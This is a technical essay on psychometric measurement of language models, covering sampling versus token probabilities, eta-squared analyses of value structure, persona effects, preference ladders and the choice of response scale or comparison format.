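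Asking the model to state its probabilities doesn't solve these problems. Thelwall and Yang asked GPT-4o mini for the percentage chance that an article belonged in each grade. In more than half of the replies, the chances for grades 1 to 4 were 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%. When the model had to choose a single grade for those articles, it chose grade 3 over 90% of the time. Scores calculated from the stated percentages also agreed much less with the expert scores than ordinary grades did.

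### How many runs can replace the probabilities

Repeated sampling at temperature 1 works with any model that allows it. It covers different chains of reasoning, and refusals show up as refusals. The number of runs needed depends on how much the rows differ. Let S be the variance of the expected scores between rows, N the sampling variance of a single answer, and *k* the number of runs in each average. For two items with similar S and N, the correlation between their averages is roughly

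*r*ₖ = *r* × S / (S + N/*k*),

where *r* is the correlation between the expected scores. To reach 90% of *r*, one needs about 9N/S runs per row. In the example, where *r* is 0.99, averages of 10 runs would correlate at 0.55, 30 runs at 0.78 and 100 runs at 0.91. About 73 runs are enough to reach the 90% mark.

If the probabilities are a hundred times closer to certainty, reaching the same threshold takes about 11,000 runs per prompt. Sampling is therefore a reasonable substitute for scoring the probabilities when several answers have substantial probabilities and the rows differ clearly, but not when the answers are nearly deterministic.

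The main difficulty in that case is that the less common answer may never appear. An answer with probability *p* appears at least once in *n* runs with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Probability of the rare answer | Chance that it appears in 10 runs | Chance that it appears in 30 runs | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 2,995 |

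The ten draws that Samway and colleagues used would therefore not include an answer with a 5% probability more often than not. This hardly affects an average over many scenarios, but it makes the estimated distribution for a single scenario quite rough.

Estimating a rare answer's probability takes many more runs than seeing the answer once. For an answer with a 1% probability, 299 runs produce about three cases on average, but the count can easily be one or five. Reducing the standard error to a fifth of the probability takes about 2,500 runs. With 57 items and 100 prompts, sampling would require more than 14 million answers, while reading the probabilities directly takes 5,700 passes through the model.

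In the study of 25 models, some items received the same answer in all 30 runs, even at temperature 1. The paper reports that no item had zero variance within any model, but this is inconsistent with its other figures. The lowest score on its 26-item deference scale was 1.01 out of 5. That score is an average of 780 answers, of which at most 11 can have been above the minimum, so at least 15 of the 26 items must have had no variance. This weakens what had looked like the best evidence that ordinary sampling avoids near-deterministic answers.

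## A study in which probabilities were used and the structure was still missing

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025; revised in 2026 and also circulated with "Behavior" in place of "Psychology") reports that eight open models gave questionnaire answers that grouped clearly by value, but the probabilities of their replies to everyday questions did not group by value at all. If near-deterministic answers were the only reason for weak structure among value items, scoring probabilities should have revealed the structure.

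This is probably the best evidence that weak structure can be real and not just a result of answers that barely vary. However, the study used the probabilities of whole replies, which depend on many things that don't affect the probability of a single digit.

### From a digit to a whole reply

The eight models are one smaller and one larger version of each of Gemma 3, GPT-OSS, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. They answered the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, which measures ten values, and a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, as well as a shorter version of each. The researchers presented the answer scale in both directions and averaged the results.

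The replies came from the *Value Portrait* benchmark, which Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) built from 104 real queries. The queries are split equally among four sources: two collections of chatbot conversations, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the advice column Dear Abby. GPT-4o wrote five replies to each query. Then 681 people, about 46 per reply, rated how similar the replies were to their own thoughts and filled in short value and personality questionnaires. A reply counts as measuring a value if people's ratings of it correlate at 0.3 or more with their scores on that value.

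A reply's label therefore depends on who agrees with it, whatever it seems to be about. When one user asked how to stop spending money out of boredom, a reply recommending urban exploration and geocaching correlated at 0.35 with hedonism and −0.34 with security, as one might expect. Another user felt lonely, and a reply advising them to get back in touch with family and old friends correlated at 0.49 with achievement and −0.34 with benevolence, even though the advice sounds benevolent.

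Some of these labels are probably due to chance. With 46 people, two unrelated scores have a correlation above 0.3 or below −0.3 about 4% of the time. The benchmark has 5,200 reply-value pairs, so chance alone would produce about 220 such correlations. Han and colleagues found 549, so as many as two-fifths of the labels could be noise.

Song and colleagues gave each model a query and calculated how probable each of the five replies was as a continuation. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product is tiny, so the researchers used logarithms, which turn it into a sum:

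log P(reply) = the sum of log P(token, given the query and the tokens before it).

For each query, they averaged the log-probabilities of the replies that measure the same value. This gave 226 scores per model, with the number per value ranging from 9 for self-direction to 45 for power.

### How eta-squared measures structure

Eta-squared (η²) is the share of the variance in item scores that is explained by which value each item targets:

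η² = sum over items of (mean of the item's value − overall mean)² / sum over items of (item's score − overall mean)².

Suppose a model answers six items, two for each of three values, with scores of 6 and 5, 4 and 3, and 2 and 1. The means for the three values are 5.5, 3.5 and 1.5, and the overall mean is 3.5. The between-value sum of squares is 16 and the total sum of squares is 17.5, so η² is 16/17.5, or about 0.91.

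If the six scores were shuffled among the items, η² would average 0.40, because similar scores would sometimes be assigned to the same value by chance. For *K* values and *N* items, this chance level is (*K* − 1)/(*N* − 1), which is 0.231 (9/39) for the 40-item questionnaire and 0.040 (9/225) for the replies.

Eta-squared (η²) resembles the formula for signal and noise, with differences between values as the signal and differences between items of the same value as the noise. But it compares items within one model, while a correlation between value items compares respondents. A model that always answers 5 to tradition items and 2 to stimulation items has an η² of 1, but its correlations over repeated runs are undefined. If personas instead raised and lowered the scores on three tradition items by the same amount, the correlations between those items would be 1, but η² could be at chance if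 the items' average scores were as far apart as those of unrelated items.

Eta-squared (η²) therefore doesn't need answers that vary between runs. The formula for restricted range adjusts for a narrower spread of respondents, so it doesn't carry over directly. But if a model gives every item a 6, η² is 0/0, and a ceiling can hide real differences between values.

### Structure in the questionnaires but not in the replies

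The table gives averages over the eight models.

| | η², questionnaire | Chance level | η², reply probabilities | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 0.526 | 0.231 | 0.038 | 0.040 |
| Personality | 0.492 | 0.093 | 0.018 | 0.029 |

η² was significantly above chance for six of the eight models on the values questionnaire and for seven on the personality questionnaire. It was not significantly above chance for any model on the replies, where Qwen2.5-72B came closest, with an η² of 0.070 for values.

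A ceiling or floor effect can't explain the missing structure. The highest possible log-probability is 0, and the models' average scores for the ten values lie between −124 and −346. The scores also vary continuously, so they don't cluster on a few numbers the way answers on a six-point scale do.

Using probabilities does not in itself remove structure either. In another part of the study, Song and colleagues scored the values questionnaire for four of the models from the probabilities of the numbered answers, much like calculating an expected score. Eta-squared averaged 0.613, compared with 0.552 for the same models' written answers. The prompts were different, so the small increase may mean nothing, but the structure clearly survived. Switching from questionnaire items to replies made it disappear.

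### What people's ratings of the replies show

To check whether the replies were too noisy to show structure in anyone, Song and colleagues split the human raters in half, took the labels from one half and calculated η² from the average ratings of the other half. For values, η² was 0.084, against a chance level of 0.023. With the same labels, the models' reply probabilities gave 0.022. The labels therefore contain some information about values despite the noise, but the reply probabilities didn't reflect it.

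For personality, the human figure was 0.032, not significantly different from the chance level of 0.018. The models' lack of personality structure in these replies is therefore weak evidence, because the people didn't clearly show any either.

Even for values, people's ratings of the replies show only weak structure. Subtracting the chance level from η² and dividing by the largest possible excess over chance gives 0.06 for those ratings and 0.38 for the models' questionnaire answers. Comparing the models' 0.526 on the questionnaire with their 0.038 on the replies therefore exaggerates how much structure is missing, because people's ratings of these replies would also be far below 0.526.

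As with language models, people's questionnaire answers predict little about how they rate a particular reply. In 24,320 ratings by 559 people, the match between a person's value profile and a reply's labels had a partial correlation of 0.06 with the person's rating. The correlation was statistically significant, and such a small effect could add up over many replies.

The human and model figures also measure different things, because people judged replies they were shown, while the researchers calculated how likely the models were to write them. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and don't compare the sizes of the two effects. The high alphas that Han and colleagues got when they had models rate the replies don't contradict the result for reply probabilities. Alpha was high because models that rated one power reply relatively high tended to do the same for others, which can happen even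 if each model's ratings of the power replies differ widely.

### How length and wording could hide a value

Every extra token lowers the log-probability of a reply, so long replies score worse than short ones whatever they recommend. The eight example replies that Han and colleagues print are between 19 and 37 words long, averaging about 29. Qwen3-235B's average score is about −141. If the examples are typical, each word lowers the score by about 5 points, and length alone would put the longest example nearly 90 points below the shortest. The model's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring values are only 27 points apart.

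Song and colleagues therefore repeated some of their analyses with the average log-probability per token. With the labels from half the raters, η² for values was 0.021, almost the same as the 0.022 for summed scores and still at chance. So length alone doesn't explain the main result, at least on average across the models. The researchers don't report per-token versions of the tests for individual models or of the persona experiment.

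The ranking of the values was much more sensitive to length. With summed scores, a model's ranking of the ten values by reply probability correlated at 0.31, on average, with its ranking on the 40-item questionnaire. With per-token scores, the correlation fell to −0.04, and a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking fell from 0.81 to 0.55. The 40-item and 21-item questionnaires correlated at 0.74, but the shorter one takes most of its items from the longer one.

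Benevolence may have caused part of this drop. In the summed scores, it ranks first for seven models and second for the eighth. All eight models scored the same replies, so the benevolence replies could have ranked high because they were shorter, and the fall in agreement after correcting for length suggests that this played a part. The ranking could also partly reflect a shared priority, since models tend to rate benevolence highly on questionnaires.

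Dividing by the number of tokens doesn't remove the effect of wording. A model may give a reply a low probability because "geocaching" is a rare word, even if the model often recommends free adventures. Suppose a value explains 6% of the variance in a measure unaffected by wording, and differences in wording add three times the original variance. The value then explains 1.5% of the total. With 226 scores, η² for a single model has to reach roughly 0.075 to be significant, and an effect of 1.5% would typically give about 0.055. So this test would usually miss a model's preference even if it were as clear as the one in the human ratings.

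The benchmark's replies were also sometimes far from what a model would write. Song and colleagues drew ten replies to each query from each model and ranked them by probability alongside the benchmark's five. Across all the models, the most probable of the five had a median rank of fourth out of fifteen. For both Gemma models, its median rank was eleventh, so for at least half of the queries, all ten of the model's own replies were more probable than any of the benchmark's. Differences among five replies that a model would hardly ever write may be a poor guide to its behaviour.

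A correlation over respondents would avoid much of this problem. A reply's length and wording are the same in every row of the data table, so they affect its average score, which the correlation subtracts. One could give a model many value anchors like those Rozen and colleagues used, calculate the probability of every reply under each anchor, and check whether the probabilities of replies that measure the same value rise and fall together. Song and colleagues did not do this, so their result doesn't show whether correlations between items would reveal a value structure in the reply probabilities.

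### Do models answer according to what they recognise?

Song and colleagues attribute the difference between questionnaires and replies to how obvious the items are. An item such as "They like to take risks" reveals what it measures, while a reply to a query about impulse spending does not. A model can recognise what the questionnaire item measures and give the answer that its training favours or that looks socially desirable. Since items for the same value call for the same kind of answer, the scores are consistent.

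The models recognised the questionnaire items much better than the replies. The researchers asked them whether each item measured a given value or trait and scored the answers from 0 to 1, with penalties for both misses and false alarms. The average was 0.70 for the value items, 0.85 for the personality items and 0.08 for the replies. A program that only compares the meanings of sentences matched 78% of the value items to the right definition but only 11% of the replies, about what guessing would give. Models may also have seen the questionnaires in training. Han, Song and colleagues (2025) set out to measure this problem in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*.

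The benchmark's labels partly explain the low score for the replies. Hardly anyone would guess that advice to call old friends measures achievement, and if some labels are accidental, the replies that carry them do not express the labelled value.

A better test is to change how obvious the items are. Song and colleagues rewrote all 84 items of the two longer questionnaires as descriptions of concrete behaviour. For example, an item about the importance of secure surroundings became one about people who "double-check the locks before bed". The eight models then answered the new versions.

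| | Original items | Rewritten items | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, values | 0.70 | 0.63 | |
| Recognition, personality | 0.85 | 0.68 | |
| η², values | 0.526 | 0.432 | 0.231 |
| η², personality | 0.492 | 0.241 | 0.093 |

Eta-squared for personality fell in all eight models, which gives the lowest p-value the test can produce with eight models (*p* = 0.004). For values, it fell in five models and rose in three, and the average change was not significant (*p* = 0.078). But the rewriting barely reduced recognition of the value items, so it was a weak test for values.

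The results fit the explanation, but they would also fit a simpler one, that concrete items bring in details unrelated to the value. One of the rewritten security items describes people who want more spending on the army and the police, and a model's answer may depend on its political leanings. Another describes people who keep hand sanitiser in the car. People might well answer such items less consistently too. Song and colleagues had no human answers to the rewritten items, so they couldn't measure how much of the fall came from less reliable questions.

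If recognition produced the structure, one might expect the models that recognise items best to give the most structured answers. The published figures allow this comparison for seven models. The rank correlation between recognition and η² is −0.04 for values, which is close to zero, and −0.75 for personality, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. GPT-OSS-120B was the best at recognising personality items and had the lowest η² on them. However, seven models are too few for a firm conclusion, and a model that can identify a trait when asked need not use this knowledge when it answers.

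The comparison of four post-trained models with their base versions supports the researchers more. Post-training raised η² on the original value items in all four pairs, by an average of 0.196, but the average change on the rewritten items was −0.006. It raised questionnaire scores for benevolence, universalism and agreeableness by an average of 0.88 points, while the corresponding reply scores didn't change on average. This suggests that post-training teaches models how to answer obvious questions about kindness without making the kinder replies in the benchmark more probable. But the base models already had an η² of 0.417 on the original value items, so much of the structure was there before post-training, and the personality items showed no consistent gain.

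Recognising what an item is about isn't necessarily a fault, since a person who cares about safety also has to recognise that an item concerns safety to answer it consistently. It becomes a problem if the answers don't carry over to the model's other behaviour. The questionnaire results are therefore poor evidence of stable values in the models' ordinary replies, but they don't show that the models adjust their answers to please the questioner.

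### Personas that change the questionnaires but not the replies

Song and colleagues also told seven of the models to answer as each of eight personas: a man, a woman, someone aged 20–39, someone over 80, someone right-wing, someone left-wing, someone with a university education and someone without one. For each persona, they recorded whether each of the ten values rose or fell compared with no persona. They then checked whether the same group scored above or below average on that value in a survey of 37,398 Europeans.

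The direction matched in 62 of 80 cases on the 40-item questionnaire but in only 40 of 80 on the reply probabilities, as expected from guessing. The researchers conclude that questionnaires can overstate how well a model simulates a group of people.

However, the reply probabilities could produce this result almost automatically. Men and women together make up the whole survey sample, so if men score above its average on a value, women must score below it. Suppose that any persona instruction shifts a model's reply probabilities for a given value in the same direction, whichever persona it names. That direction will then match the survey for either men or women on each of the ten values, but never both, which gives ten matches in twenty cases. The same is roughly true of the other pairs.

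| Number of values, out of ten, that shifted in the human direction | 40-item questionnaire | Reply probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Man, woman | 7 + 6 = 13 | 3 + 7 = 10 |
| Aged 20–39, over 80 | 10 + 9 = 19 | 2 + 7 = 9 |
| Right-wing, left-wing | 7 + 10 = 17 | 2 + 9 = 11 |
| Without a degree, with a degree | 8 + 5 = 13 | 4 + 6 = 10 |

The totals for the replies are all between 9 and 11, which would be expected if the models reacted mainly to being given any persona, rather than to the particular one. Reply length could cause such a shift in scores, because an instruction that makes every token of the benchmark's replies slightly less probable lowers the scores of long replies most, whatever the persona.

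An earlier version of the study, in which nine models rated the replies, had a similar result. The models played heroes, such as Harry Potter, and villains, such as Darth Vader. The villains scored higher than the heroes on power and achievement in the questionnaires, but the heroes scored higher on every value when the models rated replies. GPT-4o wrote all the replies, and a model playing a villain may reject most of them for their helpful tone.

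A shift that all personas share could hide a smaller shift that depends on the persona. Subtracting the male persona's reply scores from the female persona's would remove the shared shift, and one could then compare the remaining difference with the difference between men and women in the survey.

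## Graded comparisons and finer response scales

Researchers can also change the question so that a model's answers can vary. Suppose a model always prefers living in a safe neighbourhood to having an exciting job. If the neighbourhood becomes less safe one step at a time, the preference should eventually reverse. The step at which it reverses is a graded measurement of the preference, even if the model is completely certain of its choice before and after that step.

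### How a ladder turns fixed choices into a score

Suppose a ladder describes the neighbourhood in seven tiers, from least safe to safest, with the original wording at tier 4. One persona prefers the neighbourhood from tier 2 upwards, another from tier 3 and a third from tier 4. All three give the same answer to the original question, but their ladder scores are 6, 5 and 4, the number of tiers at which each prefers the neighbourhood. If scores on a ladder for another value also vary, the two sets of scores can be correlated.

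The main study of such ladders builds on a large experiment with paired choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which state of the world each model would prefer. They treated an outcome's utility as normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², so that

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

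where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle (x over y, y over z, but z over x). Coin flips would produce cycles in 25%.

If a model always chooses x over y, the formula implies only that μₓ is far above μᵧ relative to the variances. Near-certain choices therefore show the order of the outcomes but not the distances between them. With a ladder, the number of tiers needed to reverse a choice gives a rough measure of distance.

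### Building and auditing the ladders

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether a model that prefers A to B also prefers an improved A to B. They started from the outcomes of Mazeika and colleagues and removed those without a property that could vary in intensity, such as yes/no policies and sums of money. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote three worse and three better versions of each remaining outcome to form a ladder. It was told to change quality (a poor generator, an excellent generator) rather than number.

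GPT-5.5 checked the resulting 146 ladders with three tests. A ladder passed the first if GPT-5.5 chose the better tier in at least 95% of direct comparisons, and 123 ladders did. A ladder passed the second if GPT-5.5 put its seven shuffled tiers in exactly the intended order, and 109 did. For the third, GPT-5.5 judged ten times whether each step changed only the intended property, and 124 ladders passed. The experiment used the 100 ladders that passed all three.

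The third test was lenient. The judge clearly found six clean steps in only nine of the 146 ladders, while 115 had inconclusive results and were kept. This leniency matters because a single badly written step can make the study's main measure fail.

### Did incoherence remain?

Each model compared every tier with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder. It answered each comparison 20 times at temperature 0, ten times with each statement first. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the ladder statement won at tiers 1 to 7. A curve is strictly monotonic if it never falls. The researchers also tested each curve for a significant upward trend. The table gives the percentage of curves that met each standard, first without and then with step-by-step reasoning.

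| | Never falls | Significant upward trend |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0 / 80.1 | 63.5 / 58.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 / 70.7 | 79.1 / 75.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 / 74.0 | 89.6 / 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 / 74.3 | 82.3 / 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 / 58.6 | 77.2 / 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 / 58.2 | 86.1 / 76.8 |

Across all 16 configurations, which include four other models, an average of 59.5% of the curves never fell. The choices still clearly depended on the tier. A regression on the tier and the comparison statement ranked a held-out win above a held-out loss 92% of the time, compared with 66% when the tier labels were shuffled. The models also preferred the better of two tiers in about 97% of direct comparisons. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that models respond to intensity but lack the consistent ordering that coherent values require, and that earlier work overstated their coherence.

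The share of failing curves probably exaggerates the problem. Win rates were mostly near 0 or 1, which the researchers take as a sign of decisive preferences, but answers at temperature 0 don't show how strong a preference is. If a slightly awkward wording moves the probability of choosing the ladder statement from 51% to 49% at the next tier, the win rate falls from 1 to 0 and the curve fails. Repeating the question doesn't help, because the ten answers in each order are nearly identical. The high accuracy in direct comparisons doesn't rule out this explanation either, since the order of two tiers is obvious when they are side by side and differ in one respect.

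Constant answers can also make a model look more coherent than it is, because a curve that stays at 0 or 1 never falls and so passes. Even a model that chose the ladder statement with 95% probability regardless of tier would pass on about 74% of the curves. With reasoning, 42% of Opus 4.6's curves had no significant upward trend, but only 19.9% ever fell. At least 22% of its curves therefore passed without a detectable rise, which is more than a quarter of its passes. At most 58.0% of its curves rose significantly and never fell, compared with at least 58.6% for GLM-4.5 without reasoning. Under this stricter standard, Opus 4.6 loses its lead in the published ranking.

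This also complicates the finding that reasoning improves coherence. Reasoning raised the share of curves that never fall in five of the six models, but it lowered the share with a significant trend in all six, so some of the improvement may come from flatter curves. The differences between topics are even weaker evidence. Religion was among the least coherent topics, but only one of the 100 ladders was about it.

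So some incoherence remained with a wider range of questions, but its size is uncertain. A fairer test would use answer probabilities to measure how far each curve falls, and would count flat curves separately. Ajayi and colleagues also didn't correlate the ladders with one another. To test value structure, researchers could give many personas several ladders for each value and correlate the tiers at which their choices flip.

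### More points on the scale

A longer scale is a much simpler change. Suppose the leaning behind an item averages 5 on a six-point scale and has a standard deviation of only 0.2 across personas. About 99% of the answers will then be 5. On a scale from 0 to 100, each step of the shorter scale covers 20 points, so the same leaning has a standard deviation of 4. Rounding answers to multiples of *h* adds a variance of about *h*²/12, which multiplies a correlation between two such items by

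16 / (16 + *h*²/12).

This is 0.995 if the model uses every whole number and 0.88 if it uses only multiples of five. Rounding therefore does little harm as long as the model still moves between neighbouring round numbers, but the longer scale adds nothing if the model answers 80 for every persona.

Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, measured how many points models really use. Three models graded 15,406 chatbot replies on several scales. On the 0–100 scale, they used only 33 to 37 of the 101 numbers, and between 75% and 99.6% of their grades were multiples of five. To allow for numbers that models rarely use, the researchers calculated

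effective number of levels = 1 / probability that two random replies get the same grade.

The effective number of scale points used was between 7.0 and 9.9 for the 0–100 scale and between 3.3 and 4.2 for a five-point scale. The longer scale was therefore roughly two to three times as fine, although it has about twenty times as many points. A value item that gets a 5 in 95% of rows and a 4 in the rest has an effective number of 1.1. The graded replies probably differed from one another much more than a model's descriptions of itself do.

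Language models' scores have clustered at certain values in earlier studies too. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 graded summaries from 1 to 100 in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), most grades fell between 70 and 100, with peaks at round numbers. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), which used scales of 3 to 21 points, scores clustered at the midpoint and at whole numbers.

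A new scale can also change the judgement itself. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on thirteen scales. Rounding a grade out of 100 to the nearest point on a 0–5 scale moves it by at most 10 points, but the grades on these two scales differed by more than that for 5% to 24% of answers, depending on the benchmark. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs, because one unusual scale disagreed with the 0–5 scale in 23% of cases in one part of the study and 16% in another.

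More points on a scale don't necessarily make ratings more accurate. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), models agreed with people most on a 0–5 scale and least on a 0–10 scale. *What Is Missing* (2026) cites research on people suggesting that the benefits of adding points level off at about seven, and that people repeat their answers less reliably with more than ten. For a model whose answers barely vary, a 0–100 scale is worth trying, but researchers should report how many levels the model used.

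### Choosing, ranking and grading a comparison

Comparisons can separate items that would get the same rating. The table shows what each format would require for one respondent and the 57-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, not counting repeats in a different order.

| Format | What one answer provides | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, six points or 0–100 | One item's level | 57 |
| Paired choice | The order of one pair | 1,596 |
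| Best-worst choice among four | The order of five pairs out of six | 114, if each item appears eight times |
| Full ranking | The order of every pair | 1 |
| Seven-tier ladder | One tier compared with one outside statement | 399 per outside statement |

The number of queries needed for paired choice grows quickly with the number of items. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) compared 144 scenarios, which required 10,296 pairs and, with ten repeats, 102,960 queries. Best-worst choice needs fewer queries. If a model picks A as the best of four items and D as the worst, only the order of B and C remains unknown. An item's score is the number of times it was best minus the number of times it was worst, divided by its appearances. With eight appearances, as in *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025), this gives 17 possible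 scores. A ladder can take fewer queries than the table suggests, because three well-chosen questions are enough to find where the choice flips on a seven-tier ladder. But this shortcut assumes that the choice flips only once, so it can't test whether the model is coherent.

A full ranking needs only one question, but it guarantees variation only within a run, as the moral statements showed. The other formats don't guarantee variation between runs either.

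Comparisons introduce a bias towards the option in a particular position. Gondara and colleagues had models compare two replies on a five-step scale, from a strong win for one to a strong win for the other. Two models leaned towards the second reply and Nemotron towards the first. When the replies were identical, Nemotron rated them a tie only 42% of the time. Asking in both orders cancels this bias on average, but a model that always picks the first option then gives each option a win rate of exactly 0.5, which looks like indifference.

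Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, compared ratings with rankings of three statements in six models. They report that rankings distinguished the models better and depended less on temperature. The consistency scores, 0.78 to 0.93 for rankings and 0.33 to 0.85 for ratings, aren't comparable, because the first measures agreement across different orders of the statements and the second measures agreement between ordinary and reversed items. Random rankings would score about 0.66 on the ranking measure.

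Graded comparisons keep some information about how strongly a model prefers one item to another. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) paired personality statements that were about equally desirable and asked which was more accurate, on a seven-point scale. Nine models played 50 personas, first answering honestly and then trying to make a good impression. The instruction to impress significantly shifted scores for all 45 combinations of model and trait with ordinary ratings, but for only four with graded comparisons. Scores from the comparisons matched the assigned personalities less well, although most correlations stayed above 0.5. Some of that loss may be due to length, since the models gave 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons.

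Comparing two statements removes whatever raises both equally, including a general habit of agreeing, but it can also remove signal. If two values each have a variance of σ² across respondents and correlate at ρ, their difference has a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ). That variance is σ² for neighbouring values that correlate at 0.5, and 3σ² for opposed values that correlate at −0.5. A comparison between stimulation and security should therefore vary more than one between security and tradition.

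The response format may hardly matter when personas already differ a lot. *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) is one of the few direct tests of whether correlations hold when the format changes. GPT-5.4 played 50 characters in 500 scenarios, first choosing one of three strategies for handling emotions and then rating all three from 1 to 5. Every significant correlation between a personality trait and a strategy had the same sign in both formats.

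### The correlations that ranking forces

If respondents distribute a fixed number of points among *k* values, every respondent has the same total. The variance of the total is therefore zero. If each value has a variance of σ² and the average correlation between values is *r̄*, then

*k*σ² + *k*(*k* − 1)σ²*r̄* = 0, so *r̄* = −1/(*k* − 1).

When respondents rank ten values, the average correlation between the ranks is −0.11, and when they rank two it is −1, whatever they value. *Does Self-Objectification Entail an Opposition Between Appearance and Competence?* gives a human example. People ranked ten attributes of their bodies, five about appearance and five about competence. The rank totals for the two groups of attributes correlated at exactly −1, and would have done so even if nobody saw any conflict between looking good and being healthy.

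For Schwartz values, this drawback is smaller than it seems. Ten values spaced evenly around a perfect circle, with correlations equal to the cosine of the angle between them, also have an average correlation of exactly −0.11. The usual centring of ratings imposes the same constraint, because each respondent's centred scores sum to zero. Ranking therefore doesn't prevent a circle from appearing. But random rankings also average −0.11, so a few negative correlations are no evidence of conflict between values. The evidence has to come from the pattern, with neighbouring values correlating well above −0.11 and opposite values well below it. With ratings, unlike rankings, researchers can also go back to the uncentred scores.

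Okada and colleagues avoid fixed totals by estimating each trait's level from the comparisons with a statistical model. This works best when some pairs contain a reversed statement. If every statement counts equally in favour of its trait, raising all the traits by the same amount changes none of the comparisons. The Portrait Values Questionnaire has no reversed items, so comparisons between its items would give the model much less information about the overall level of the traits.

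### Which format suits which cause

If a model's answers cluster at the top of the scale, a graded comparison between equally desirable statements is probably the best choice, preferably with statements about opposed values. A model can rate both safety and excitement as very important, but it can't prefer each to the other. A 0–100 scale may also help if the model distinguishes between, say, 85 and 95.

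A model that habitually picks the midpoint needs a response format without one. *Gamification with Purpose* (2025) used best-worst choice instead of ratings partly to avoid midpoint answers, though its respondents were people. A scale with an even number of options also works. The seven-point comparison used by Okada and colleagues would not work, because its middle option lets a model avoid choosing.

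*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that paired choices often get an answer where an open question gets a hedge, so they can reduce refusals. However, in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), an Opus model still refused 5.1% of forced choices between values in English. An answer the model gives only because it has no other option may also not reflect a preference. It is safer to ask again with "equal" and "it depends" among the options, and to check whether the correlations depend on items for which the model prefers those answers.

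A ladder is useful when the model always makes the same choice, because it moves the question towards the point where the answer flips. If a service returns token probabilities, they are cheaper to use, and they can be combined with a ladder to distinguish a near-tie from a firm preference. If the choice stays the same from tier 1 to tier 7, the comparison statement is too weak or too strong, and the researcher needs a different one before drawing any conclusion about that value.
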